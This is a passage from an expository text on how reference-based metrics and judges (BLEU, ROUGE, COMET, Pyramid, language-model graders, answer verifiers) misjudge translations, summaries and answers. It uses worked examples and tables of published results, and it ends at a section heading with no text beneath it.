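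One design choice was whether to combine four models, which favours wordings to which all four assign high probability. On the 2019 sentences, combining them raised BLEU against ordinary references from 41.1 to 43.6 and lowered it against rewritten ones from 13.6 to 13.3. The first version therefore used four models and the second used one. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models promotes average, literal language, which scores well against ordinary references.

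The two versions also differed in their tuning sentences. The first used the whole 2018 test, half of which was originally German, and the second used only the half that was originally English. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the first version also scored higher on ordinary BLEU on the English half alone, by 53.9 to 47.1.

### What learned metrics repair

Learned metrics partly reduce this problem. With the same ordinary references from 2019, BERTScore and a similar metric, YiSi-1, each reached a τ of 0.78, compared with BLEU's 0.72. To handle the aspirin example, a metric's score must hardly change under a paraphrase but drop sharply when "not" is removed. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on both kinds of change in six Indian languages and found that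 some handled them better than others. For translation, the 29 metrics in the study generally reflected fluency better than adequacy.

Learned metrics are still biased towards the reference's style. When Freitag and colleagues switched to the rewritten references, BERTScore's τ rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and YiSi-1's from 0.78 to 0.84. Both rose by about 0.1 on the 2018 test. Rewording the references would have made little difference if these metrics measured only meaning.

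*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) shows the same effect for a single sentence. It compares one Czech machine translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" with 13 good reference translations. BLEU scores ranged from 10 to 100, depending on the reference. The 2020 version of COMET, whose scores can exceed 100, stayed between 114 and 131 for twelve of the references, so most rewording changed its score little. It fell to 78 against the thirteenth, which was the best human translation of the set and had restructured the sentence.

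COMET also receives the source, which could in principle show that an unusual wording is correct, but the swaps by Gain and colleagues showed that the source has little effect on its score.

### More references

A wrong candidate can still outscore a correct one when the judge has several references. Collecting more references is the usual remedy because it gives a correct candidate more chances to match one, and BLEU was intended to work with several. In the aspirin example, suppose a second translator writes "The patient stopped taking aspirin in March". The correct candidate has an F1 of 0.53 against this reference and the wrong one 0.57, so the wrong one stays ahead whether the judge averages each candidate's two scores or takes the higher.

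Now suppose the second translator writes exactly the correct candidate. Against this new reference, the correct candidate scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0.80. The correct candidate then averages 0.875 across the two references and the wrong one 0.867, so the correct one is only barely ahead despite a perfect match. Taking each candidate's higher score works better here, giving 1 for the correct candidate and 0.93 for the wrong one.

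Zouhar and Bojar measured the benefit on English–Czech news. Each sentence had four references: two from ordinary translation companies, one from a better company and one from translation scholars. They again used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with human raters on pairs of translations of the same sentence.

| Metric | Weakest reference | Better company's reference | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
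| BLEU | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| chrF | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.147 |
| COMET-22 | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Mean of six metrics | 0.129 | 0.154 | 0.166 |

Better references and more references both helped, especially for metrics that match words or characters. COMET-22 gained little, but with the weakest single reference it already agreed with people better than BLEU did with all four. Anyone still using BLEU would gain more from changing the metric than from buying three extra translations. All of these figures are low in absolute terms, since a τ of 0.166 means putting about 58% of pairs in the right order.

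The scholars' translations were the most expensive and the best in quality, but they ranked second as references, with a mean of 0.147. The scholars had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made their translations harder to match with fairly literal machine output. Zouhar and Bojar expect such references to work better as machine translation becomes more fluent.

With references drawn at random from a larger pool that included edited versions, agreement kept improving up to about seven references per sentence and hardly improved after that. Editing the references also helped, even when the editors had no training in translation. Their revisions raised the average agreement for each of the four references by 0.011 to 0.019.

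They also wrote a program to divide a budget between better and additional references, assuming that the better company charges twice as much as an ordinary one and the scholars three times as much. With enough money for two or three of the cheapest translations per sentence, the best plan was to buy better references for some sentences before buying a second reference for every sentence. With larger budgets, the best plan was to buy several references per sentence. The program used quality values derived from the same small dataset, so the exact mix may not carry over to other languages.

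Freitag and colleagues had found much less benefit from extra references when ranking whole systems. BLEU with two ordinary references reached a τ of 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 of the better one alone. The two studies don't really conflict. On a single sentence, much of the error comes from the words one translator happened to choose, and averaging over translators reduces it. Over 1,997 sentences, those errors mostly cancel out even with one translator, but the literal style that translators share remains, and a second translation in the same style doesn't remove it.

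Machine paraphrasing is a cheaper way to vary the wording of references. Bawden and colleagues trained several paraphrasing models and added up to 20 rewritten versions of each English reference. Adding five raised BLEU's system-level correlation with human ratings by an average of 0.017 to 0.024, depending on the method, and adding more brought no further gain. The best metrics in the same WMT campaign had correlations that were higher than plain BLEU's by an average of 0.079.

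To find out why the gains were so small, they counted how often the extra references changed BLEU's choice between two translations of the same sentence. The best method corrected 9.6% of the choices, but the methods made almost as many right choices wrong as they corrected. For 500 German–English sentences, they also collected five careful paraphrases by native English speakers, which corrected 8.3% of the choices and made 6.5% wrong. A new reference adds words that any translation can match, including a wrong one.

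Many of the new wordings were also irrelevant to the translations under test. Even with the paraphrases, the systems' output still contained common phrases, such as "according to the", that earned no credit. Bawden and colleagues therefore tried building paraphrases around phrases that most of the better systems had used. This gave the largest average gain at system level, 0.025, but by a very small margin.

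### The same penalty in mathematics

An answer verifier decides whether a model's final answer matches the answer key. In mathematics, it has to recognise that "1/2", "0.5" and "\frac{1}{2}" (written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for formulas) are the same number. Benchmarks use verifiers to calculate scores, and developers use them to reward models during training.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four of these evaluators on 4,990 correct answers, about 3,000 from existing datasets and 2,000 generated for the test. A program rewrote each answer in ways that cannot change its value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false rejection, and nobody has to check it by hand. The program also made wrong answers, for example by adding one to a number.

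| Verifier | Correct rewrites accepted | Off-by-one answers accepted, key below 10,000 | Off-by-one answers accepted, key 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up program from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-step checker | 87.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, and their percentages differ by 26 points. Each percentage covers only the kinds of answer that the setting is meant to handle, so the two rows cover slightly different sets of rewrites. The two settings gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the full set of 31,266 rewrites. Xin notes that published benchmark results almost never include the setting.

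Trivial differences in spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX setting's false rejections and 74% of the plain-expression setting's. For example, both settings rejected one half written as a LaTeX fraction when a full stop followed it. These figures depend on the mix of rewrites, about half of which involved spaces or punctuation. Real models don't add stray full stops that often, so a benchmark that uses the LaTeX setting doesn't necessarily lose a fifth of its correct answers.

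The three-step checker first compares the text, then checks whether the two numbers are close, and finally tries algebra. It accepted every correct rewrite on which it reached a verdict, but returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. Its second step allows a difference of one part in 10,000. This is useful when a model writes 0.33333 for 1/3, but it also lets 10,001 pass for 10,000, which is wrong if the question asks how many ways there are to arrange a set of objects. The checker therefore accepted all 206 off-by-one answers to questions whose key was 10,000 or more.

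Short factual answers involve the same trade-off. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check 141 answers to trivia and encyclopedia questions. Exact match, which accepts only the reference's own wording, rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

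### Language-model judges are strict too

A language model can recognise a paraphrase, so using one as the judge might be expected to prevent most false rejections. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests this on South Korean fire-safety law. The researchers collected questions the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and also judged each answer against the official reply. Two of the researchers then graded the answers themselves, using the official replies and the relevant statutes.

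| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% (false acceptance) |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% (false rejection) | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the researchers on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all of its errors were rejections of correct answers. The researchers accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%, so the judge understated the model's accuracy by about ten percentage points. It rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8 out of 72.0) and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones (0.9 out of 28.0).

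Most of the false rejections occurred when the reference answer was brief and the candidate answer was more specific. The judge was instructed to accept an answer only if it was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so extra detail should not have counted against it. Chae and colleagues attribute these rejections to the judge treating the reference answer as an absolute standard. They also mention correct answers that were rejected for being too general, which the instruction may have caused.

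GPT-4o dates from 2024, but a newer model shows the same imbalance. Feng and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to grade 998 answers from an existing collection and had people check the facts in 400 of them. The table gives each grader's average error, weighted to represent all 998. For a grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, these averages are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance.

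| Grader | Marks lost by correct answers | Marks given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Word-overlap F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Answer contains the reference | 28% | 6% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 15% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, yes or no, with references only | 20% | 3% |
| DeepSeek, with references and retrieved facts | 8% | 7% |

Word-overlap F1, the measure from the start of the aspirin example, gave correct answers only a third of the marks they deserved, partly because many of the answers were full sentences and the references were only a few words long. The yes-or-no judge did much better but still rejected one correct answer in five. In an earlier set of 624 answers, a judge of this kind rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of the 66 involved incomplete reference lists, and recognising paraphrases doesn't help when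 the correct answer is missing from the list.

The last row shows Feng and colleagues' own grader, which accepts any answer that matches a reference and checks the rest against a short note of facts from Wikipedia. It more than halved the false rejections, but it accepted wrong answers more often than the yes-or-no judge did. A loosely worded note, for example, can appear to support a wrong answer.

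## Why a good summary can disagree with the reference summary

Summaries are especially likely to contain correct statements that are missing from the reference, because an article contains more facts than a summary has room for. Two writers can summarize the same article accurately but choose different facts. A judge that has only one of their summaries as its reference can't use it to verify facts that appear only in the other.

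### Two faithful summaries of one article

Suppose a local news article reports six facts about a fire, and a summary has room for three statements.

| Statement | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire destroyed a warehouse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody was hurt | Yes | | Yes |
| Police suspect arson | Yes | | |
| Sixty firefighters attended | | Yes | |
| The road outside is closed | | Yes | |
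| The owner plans to rebuild | | | |
| The warehouse was uninsured (not in the article) | | | Yes |

Candidate A is entirely true, while candidate B contains an invented statement. A judge can apply the earlier formulas for precision, recall and F1 to facts instead of words. Candidate A shares one of its three facts with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.33. Candidate B shares two, so all three of its scores are 0.67, twice as high as candidate A's despite the invented statement.

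This judge compared the facts correctly. Neither the sixty firefighters nor the missing insurance appears in the reference, so the judge cannot tell which is true without the article.

The reference is still useful because it records one writer's opinion of what matters. The six facts allow 20 three-fact summaries, but only ten mention the fire, and leaving it out would be a real fault. Of those ten, one scores 1, six score 0.67 and three score 0.33. All ten are true, but candidate B scores at least as high as nine of them.

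*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes the early Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), annual tests that began in 2001 and compared each system's summary with a single human one. One analysis of the first results found that the choice of human summary affected the scores more than the choice of system did. Another found that some systems had lost too many marks for including content that people considered highly relevant but that the human summary lacked.

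### What ROUGE rewards

Automatic methods for comparing summaries usually count shared words. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures called Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation (ROUGE). ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

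Lin (2004) compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates contain three of the reference's four words and one of its three pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score them equally. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reference is "police the gunman" for the first candidate and "the gunman" for the second, so their ROUGE-L recalls are 0.75 and 0.50.

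Researchers now often report the F1 version, so a high score requires roughly the same facts as the reference, in roughly the same words.

One example is the CNN/DailyMail article about a luxury handbag, whose reference summary omits the price and the rubies. Zhang and colleagues print two summaries of the article by versions of GPT-3. The instruction-tuned version's summary includes the price, the rubies and the investment value, and they judge it faithful and coherent. The other version's summary wrongly calls the bag the most expensive in the world, but it repeats the reference's phrases about exclusivity and investment almost word for word.

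The wrong summary contains 22 of the reference's 35 words and the faithful one contains only 6, so their ROUGE-1 recall is 0.63 and 0.17. The wrong summary is about twice as long, which helps its recall, but it also has a higher F1, 0.42 to 0.17.

ROUGE is still very common. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three conference series in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore.

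### How rankings change with the reference

*References Matter* also measured how much results depend on whose summary is used as the reference. The study used SummEval; DUC2004, which has four human summaries for most documents; and GUMSum, which has five for each of 48 documents from 12 genres.

The researchers first scored the human summaries against one another. The average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100, which is low for texts used as the standard. On SummEval, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among the human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on average, while the range across the systems' summaries was less than 20 points.

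They then picked one reference at random for each document, scored every system against the chosen references, and ranked the systems. They repeated this 100 times, and the table gives the average Kendall's τ between pairs of rankings. METEOR is a word-matching metric that also credits synonyms and different word endings, and BLEURT is a learned metric trained on human ratings.

| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
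|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A τ of 0.51 means that two draws put about 76% of system pairs in the same order. In the worst case on SummEval, two ROUGE-1 rankings disagreed on slightly more pairs than they agreed on. The other two columns are less informative because four systems make only six pairs, and reversing one pair changes τ by 0.33. The researchers suspect that the rankings on DUC2004 were stable because its summaries are so short.

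Each newly drawn reference changes the wording as well as the choice of facts, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT penalize rewording less than ROUGE does and were more stable on SummEval, so wording probably explains much of ROUGE's instability there. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one.

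### When more references help

A stable ranking can still be wrong, so *References Matter* also compared the metrics with human ratings of individual summaries. On SummEval, agreement with the raters improved steadily as references were added. On GUMSum, extra references made no difference or slightly reduced agreement, so the paper's conclusion that more references "consistently" improve agreement is too broad.

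SummEval's ratings cover 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, while GUMSum's cover four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *References Matter* connects the weaker GUMSum results with earlier evidence that metrics agree less with people as summaries improve. On a five-point scale, the four models' average ratings for relevance ranged only from 4.07 to 4.26, and the human references averaged 4.22. Using more references can average out one writer's choice of facts, but it can't separate systems that hardly differ in quality.

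Another possible reason is that GUMSum's writers followed stricter guidelines and produced more similar summaries, so each additional one contributed less new content. The datasets also differ in genre, so the comparison can't establish which explanation is right.

Extra references can also fail to help when the systems being evaluated are weak. In *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022), four writers answered each question about a science-fiction story with a summary of the relevant parts. Two answers to the same question shared only 33% of their distinct words, compared with 20% for answers about different stories. Raters gave the human answers 91 points out of 100 overall, compared with 18 and 28 for two systems based on BART, a language model from before the chatbot era.

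Across all these summaries, ROUGE-1 correlated with the ratings at 0.63, because it usually ranked the human summaries highest. Among the models' summaries alone, the correlation was −0.07. Using fewer references hardly changed the results. The better system's ROUGE-1 score averaged 37.9 across the four references and 41.5 against the closest one, so the references produced similar scores despite their differences.

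### Replacing the references for XSum

XSum is a harder case because many of its references contain details that the article lacks, so a faithful summary can't match them. Zhang and colleagues studied the consequences using models from around 2022. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still one of the clearest tests of what better references can do.

The researchers collected summaries from 18 systems, each a combination of model and prompt, for the same 200 articles whose references they had tested. Crowd workers rated the summaries for faithfulness, coherence and relevance. The researchers then ranked the systems by each metric and by each rating, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

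On CNN/DailyMail, the τ between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was 0.54. On XSum it was −0.27, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. The τ was also negative for BERTScore (−0.23) and BLEURT (−0.08), even though both tolerate paraphrase better than ROUGE-L does.

This is probably partly because some systems imitate the references. Two models trained on XSum had faithfulness scores of 0.57 and 0.58, while instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored 0.97 without seeing any references. When the researchers showed GPT-3 five XSum articles with their references as examples, its score fell to 0.77.

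Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers through Upwork, after testing their summaries in a trial round. They took 50 articles from each dataset and had three writers summarise each one in about 50 words. Raters gave a sample of 100 of these summaries an average faithfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the two datasets' original references. ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum became much more positive when the freelancers' summaries replaced the original references.

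This supports the claim that bad references caused the negative correlation, but the test was small, covering one metric and one quality on 50 articles, and the researchers call it an initial study. The new references also differed from XSum's in more than faithfulness, since they were about twice as long and there were three per article instead of one.

Better references also don't determine which facts a summary should contain. Annotators who compared the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's preferred each about equally often overall, but individual annotators had consistent preferences. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) cites a related result from the same period: people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of specially trained models, even though GPT-3's scored much lower on automatic metrics.

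### Weighting facts by agreement among writers

The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004, uses disagreement among writers to estimate which facts matter. Several people summarise the same material. Annotators divide the summaries into facts, called summary content units, and match them by meaning. Each fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In an example from Nenkova and colleagues, all six writers reported that the executive José Ignacio López had left General Motors for Volkswagen, but only three gave the date, March 1993. The move has a weight of 6 and the date a weight of 3. Usually a few facts have high weights and many have a weight of 1, which gives the pyramid its shape.

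An annotator then finds these facts in the candidate. The original score is

P = D ÷ Max,

where D is the total weight of the candidate's facts and Max is the highest total possible for a summary with that number of facts.

Suppose four people summarise the article about the fire. All four mention the fire, three say that nobody was hurt, two mention the suspected arson, two the sixty firefighters, one the closed road, and none the plan to rebuild. If each fact is weighted by the number of people who mention it, the best three-fact summary has a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Candidate A gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so its score is 7/9 = 0.78, up from 0.33 with the single reference.

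Candidate B gets 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, so it also scores 0.78. An invented statement has a weight of zero, as does a fact that no writer chose. If candidate A mentioned the plan to rebuild instead of the closed road, its score would fall to 0.67, below candidate B's. The Pyramid method is fairer to summaries that choose unusual facts, but it doesn't test whether a statement is true.

Annotators match facts by meaning, so the method can show how much the choice of facts matters apart from wording. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three sets of about ten news articles. When they used a single reference, the score of one summary ranged from around 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on who wrote the reference.

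They then treated the verdicts based on nine references as correct and checked how often using fewer references changed the verdict on a pair of summaries. This happened 35% of the time with one reference, 14% with four and 10% with five. Many of these errors were small, such as treating two equally good summaries as different. The order of two summaries was clearly reversed in 8% of comparisons with one reference and almost never with four. The researchers recommend four or five references. Teufel and van Halteren, who required nearly identical rankings, concluded that 20 to 30 were necessary.

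Most summarisation datasets have one reference per document, so every fact would have the same weight. Matching the facts to each new candidate summary also takes skilled work. *QAPyramid* (2024) notes that annotators need to list the reference facts only once per dataset, but that even a later definition of a single fact remains ambiguous. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a less laborious version from 2019 that doesn't merge or weight the facts, and programs that extract facts automatically. Dropping the weights saves work but removes the method's estimate of which facts matter.

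The extra work may not produce a better ranking of systems. At DUC 2005, two people rated how well 25 systems' summaries responded to the assigned topics. A recall-based Pyramid score correlated with their ratings at 0.81 and 0.90, and ROUGE-2, which also used several references, at 0.92 and 0.88. Unlike ROUGE-2, the Pyramid method identifies which important facts a summary lacks.

### Judging against the article

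Comparing a summary with its article does not depend on any one writer's choices, but it requires access to the article and a judge that can handle its length. Some source-based metrics test whether the article supports each statement in the summary. A perfect metric of this kind would reject the claim about insurance and accept the one about sixty firefighters, but it would also accept a summary that left out the fire. Real metrics can fail on text unlike the kind researchers usually test. Dai and colleagues cite correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human ratings for news and −0.03 to 0.11 for biomedical text.

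Other source-based metrics try to measure whether the summary contains the important material. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) proposes a metric that assigns a weight to each word or short phrase in an article. The weight is high if the phrase is frequent in the article but rare in other documents. The metric adds up the weights of the phrases that recur in the summary, divides by the total for the article, and lowers the score of long summaries. Without this length penalty, a copy of the whole article would get the highest score.

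The length penalty doesn't fully address the criticism that such metrics reward copying. Gigant and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could score well by extracting the phrases with the highest weights, but they expect other metrics, such as fluency metrics, to detect this. Their metric also depends on the summary using the article's vocabulary, so it can penalise a faithful summary that rewords the article.

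In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found evidence of a similar weakness in learned metrics. Reference-free scores for summaries and dialogue appeared to depend on word overlap, length and how predictable the text was. For summaries, the metrics often misranked the best systems that wrote in their own words. Durmus and colleagues reduced these errors by designing a metric to avoid such cues.

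Copied passages in the freelancers' summaries averaged about 2 words, compared with 12 in GPT-3's, yet annotators liked the two kinds of summary equally. A metric that rewards copying would favour GPT-3's summaries, even though the copying made no difference to these readers.

Human ratings also depend on whether people compare the summary with a reference. Gigant and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that ratings made with a reference correlated very weakly with those made without one, which favoured longer summaries. A metric can therefore look good or bad depending on which ratings its developers use.

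### Combining the article and the reference

Gigant and colleagues also combined their metric with ROUGE-1 to make the score less sensitive to a poor reference. They ranked systems by each score and compared the rankings with human ratings of relevance. The table gives the rank correlations for these scores and for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model used as a judge without references.

| Score | News (SummEval) | Scientific papers | Government reports |
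|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Source-based metric | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Source-based metric and ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Language model | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Language model and ROUGE-1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Adding ROUGE-1 improved the language model's ranking on all three datasets, most on the long documents, so the references still contained useful information about what mattered. On government reports, where the references are summaries that experts wrote to accompany the reports, ROUGE-1 alone did best. The two sets of long documents have only 18 documents and 12 systems each, so small differences between scores mean little.

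In another test, Gigant and colleagues gradually replaced references with three random sentences from the source. ROUGE-1's agreement with the raters fell, and the combined score's agreement fell less. The combination is therefore most useful when nobody has checked the references, but it can make the ranking worse when the references are good.

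## How wrong answers pass

The summary with the invented claim about insurance outscored an accurate one because the reference didn't mention insurance. A wrong answer can also pass because the reference contains the same mistake, or because the judge has enough evidence to catch the error but overlooks a small difference, such as a missing "not".

### When the candidate repeats the reference's mistake

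In the hospital files, the translator and the translation system both turned "mayo" into "March" in the same 20 of 100 notes. If each had independently misread the month in 20% of notes and picked one of the other eleven months at random, they would have agreed on the same wrong month in only about 0.4% of notes (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/11). The danger is a common cause, which here is the resemblance between "mayo" and "marzo", the Spanish word for March. Similar language models probably share many such causes, so a reference written by one model is a poor check on another.

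Kim and colleagues designed their REBEAL benchmark to measure how metrics respond to a faulty reference. They took 705 English segments with good references in German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged each reference in up to seven ways. They then scored the same candidate against the clean reference and the damaged one. Their main measure is the violation rate,

ν = (1/N) Σ 1[M(h, r) < M(h, r̃)],

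where h is the candidate, r the clean reference, r̃ the damaged one and M the metric's score. The bracket counts 1 when the damaged reference gives the higher score and 0 otherwise, so a rate of 0.10 means that this happened in 10% of the N segments.

Three of the eight metrics did not use references, so their scores could not change. The table gives the rates for the other five, averaged across the three languages. UniTE, xCOMET and MetricX are learned metrics.

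| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Fragments left in English | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Whole reference in a third language | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Replaced by a neighbouring segment | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
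| Statement negated | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Names swapped | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Most of the rates are low, but a bad reference can still distort the scores of a metric with a low rate. Only the reference changes, so a judge guided by the source would give the candidate the same score each time. chrF instead lowered the score by an average of 20 points when the reference had typing errors and 5 points when it had the wrong polarity. REBEAL counts these drops as successes, although they penalise a candidate for faults in its reference. Because chrF matches characters, it would also reward a candidate that repeated the wrong polarity. REBEAL doesn't include such candidates, so its evidence about false acceptance is only indirect.

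The third-language row is also ambiguous. A Spanish reference for a German candidate can still have the right meaning, so there is some reason for a metric that compares meaning across languages to keep its score steady. MetricX's score fell by only 0.8 points on average when the reference was in a third language, compared with 7.1 when the reference was replaced by a neighbouring segment. This tolerance becomes a problem when the candidate is in the wrong language, as with the Russian texts that metrics scored above Kazakh ones.

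### The puzzle of the swapped names

Kim and colleagues conclude that swapped names are the one kind of damage that no metric detects. The chrF result is too extreme to support that conclusion, because scores rose by an average of 43 points on a scale of 100 rather than staying level. If a candidate has the right name, replacing that name in the reference removes matching characters, so the score should fall slightly. A few changed names cannot easily produce a large rise in nearly every segment.

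In the paper's procedure, a program called spaCy finds the names in a reference, and GPT-5.5 suggests a different name of the same type for each. But the printed example changes more than a name. Its source, "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours", contains no name. The clean German reference means roughly "When it is charged, I have a runtime of about 4 hours". The damaged one is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", or "Weber charged, it lasts roughly 4 hours". The surname Weber appears where a German reader would expect "voll" (fully), and most of the other words also differ from the clean reference.

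The paper doesn't explain why the rise was so large. A plausible conjecture is that the program may have swapped names in a different translation of each segment that closely resembled the candidate. This would also explain why the rise shrank from 49 points at the lowest level of swapping to 33 at the highest, since each new name would make the text less like the candidate.

If the conjecture is right, 0.98 overstates how often chrF misses a wrong name. The learned metrics' rates of 0.27 and 0.23 come from the same pairs, so they may be too high as well. These rates are also based on fewer segments than the rest of the table, because spaCy found names in only 425 of the German references, 366 of the Korean and 347 of the Chinese.

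Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by taking the lower of xCOMET's score and that of its reference-free counterpart. At the lowest level of swapping, this cut xCOMET's violation rate from 0.38 to 0.21. But the reference-free score was the lower one in 55 to 80% of segments, so the fix worked mainly by discarding the reference.

### When the reference is silent

A reference offers no direct evidence about a subject it doesn't mention. Suppose a system translates the hospital note as "The patient has not taken aspirin since March because of a stomach ulcer", and the Spanish says nothing about an ulcer. All eight words of the reference reappear, so recall is perfect. The five extra words lower precision to 8/13 and F1 to 0.76. This is still slightly higher than the F1 of the correct paraphrase, "The patient has been off aspirin since March", which had 0.75, so counting words ranks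 an invented diagnosis above a harmless rewording.

A language-model judge can recognise that the claim about the ulcer is new, but it still needs a rule for claims the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Rejecting them all would fail the accurate summary that mentions sixty firefighters, while accepting them all would pass the summary that calls the warehouse uninsured.

An evaluator can also miss an omission when the reference has the same one. If an AI-written note and the clinician's note both leave out an allergy, comparing the two won't reveal the error.

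Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, tested an extreme case of invention, in which there was nothing to translate and so any output was invented. They paired 40 Chinese texts, ranging from punctuation marks to passages of a sentence or more, with an empty source and an empty reference. One metric based on a language model, mr7.2.1, gave all 40 its lowest possible score, and string-matching metrics behaved similarly. Two other metrics, Polycand-2 and UvA-MT, scored the longer texts higher than the shorter ones. Some of the ten longest scored near the middle of the range these metrics gave to real translations.

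Both of those metrics are reference-free, so they could not use the empty reference, but the empty source should have been enough for them to penalise the text. The test is small and artificial, but it suggests that a metric with access to the source may still fail to penalise text that has no basis in it.

### Differences that judges overlook

Some wrong answers pass even though the judge has a correct reference that covers the point. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) tested metrics that had agreed well with human ratings of fluency and consistency on SummEval. The researchers replaced every person's name with another name from the article, which made the summaries false, and put every verb into its dictionary form, which made them ungrammatical. As Dai and colleagues describe the results, the metrics failed to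 detect this damage.

The correlations were misleading because a system that writes relevant summaries often writes fluent and accurate ones too, so a metric that measures only relevance will also correlate with ratings of accuracy. To separate the qualities, Ernst and colleagues sorted summaries into groups with similar human ratings for one quality, such as relevance, and measured the metric's correlation with another quality within each group. This prevents differences in relevance from making a metric look good at judging accuracy.

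WMT's 2025 campaign tested more directly whether metrics can find errors. Participants had to mark the faulty characters in each translation and label every error minor or major. The organisers combined precision and recall over characters into an F1 score, with half credit for a faulty character marked with the wrong severity. Suppose the source means "We don't speak Italian", the candidate has "Spanish", and an annotator marks that word as a major error. A metric that marks "speak Spanish" as a major error finds all 7 faulty characters but marks 13, so its F1 is 0.70. If it labels the error minor instead, its F1 falls to 0.35.

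Lavie and colleagues report that metrics remained well behind human annotators on this task and that results varied widely between language pairs.

The same campaign included challenge sets, which researchers design to expose particular weaknesses. According to Lavie and colleagues, these showed that metrics could give undue credit to fluent text with irrelevant content, had systematic gender biases and agreed poorly with people on languages with little data. In a set from Knowles and colleagues, UvA-MT gave a barely trained translation system about the same score as strong competition entries, though the system's output was almost entirely unreadable. UvA-MT relies on the probability a language model assigns to the text. The bad output was repetitive and therefore easy to predict, which may explain its high score.

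ACES, a larger challenge set, covers 68 translation phenomena across many language pairs. Knowles and colleagues note that it also showed that metrics, especially reference-free ones, have problems with text in the wrong language. A reference in the right language at least gives a string-matching metric a basis for rejecting such text.

### Planting errors for language-model judges

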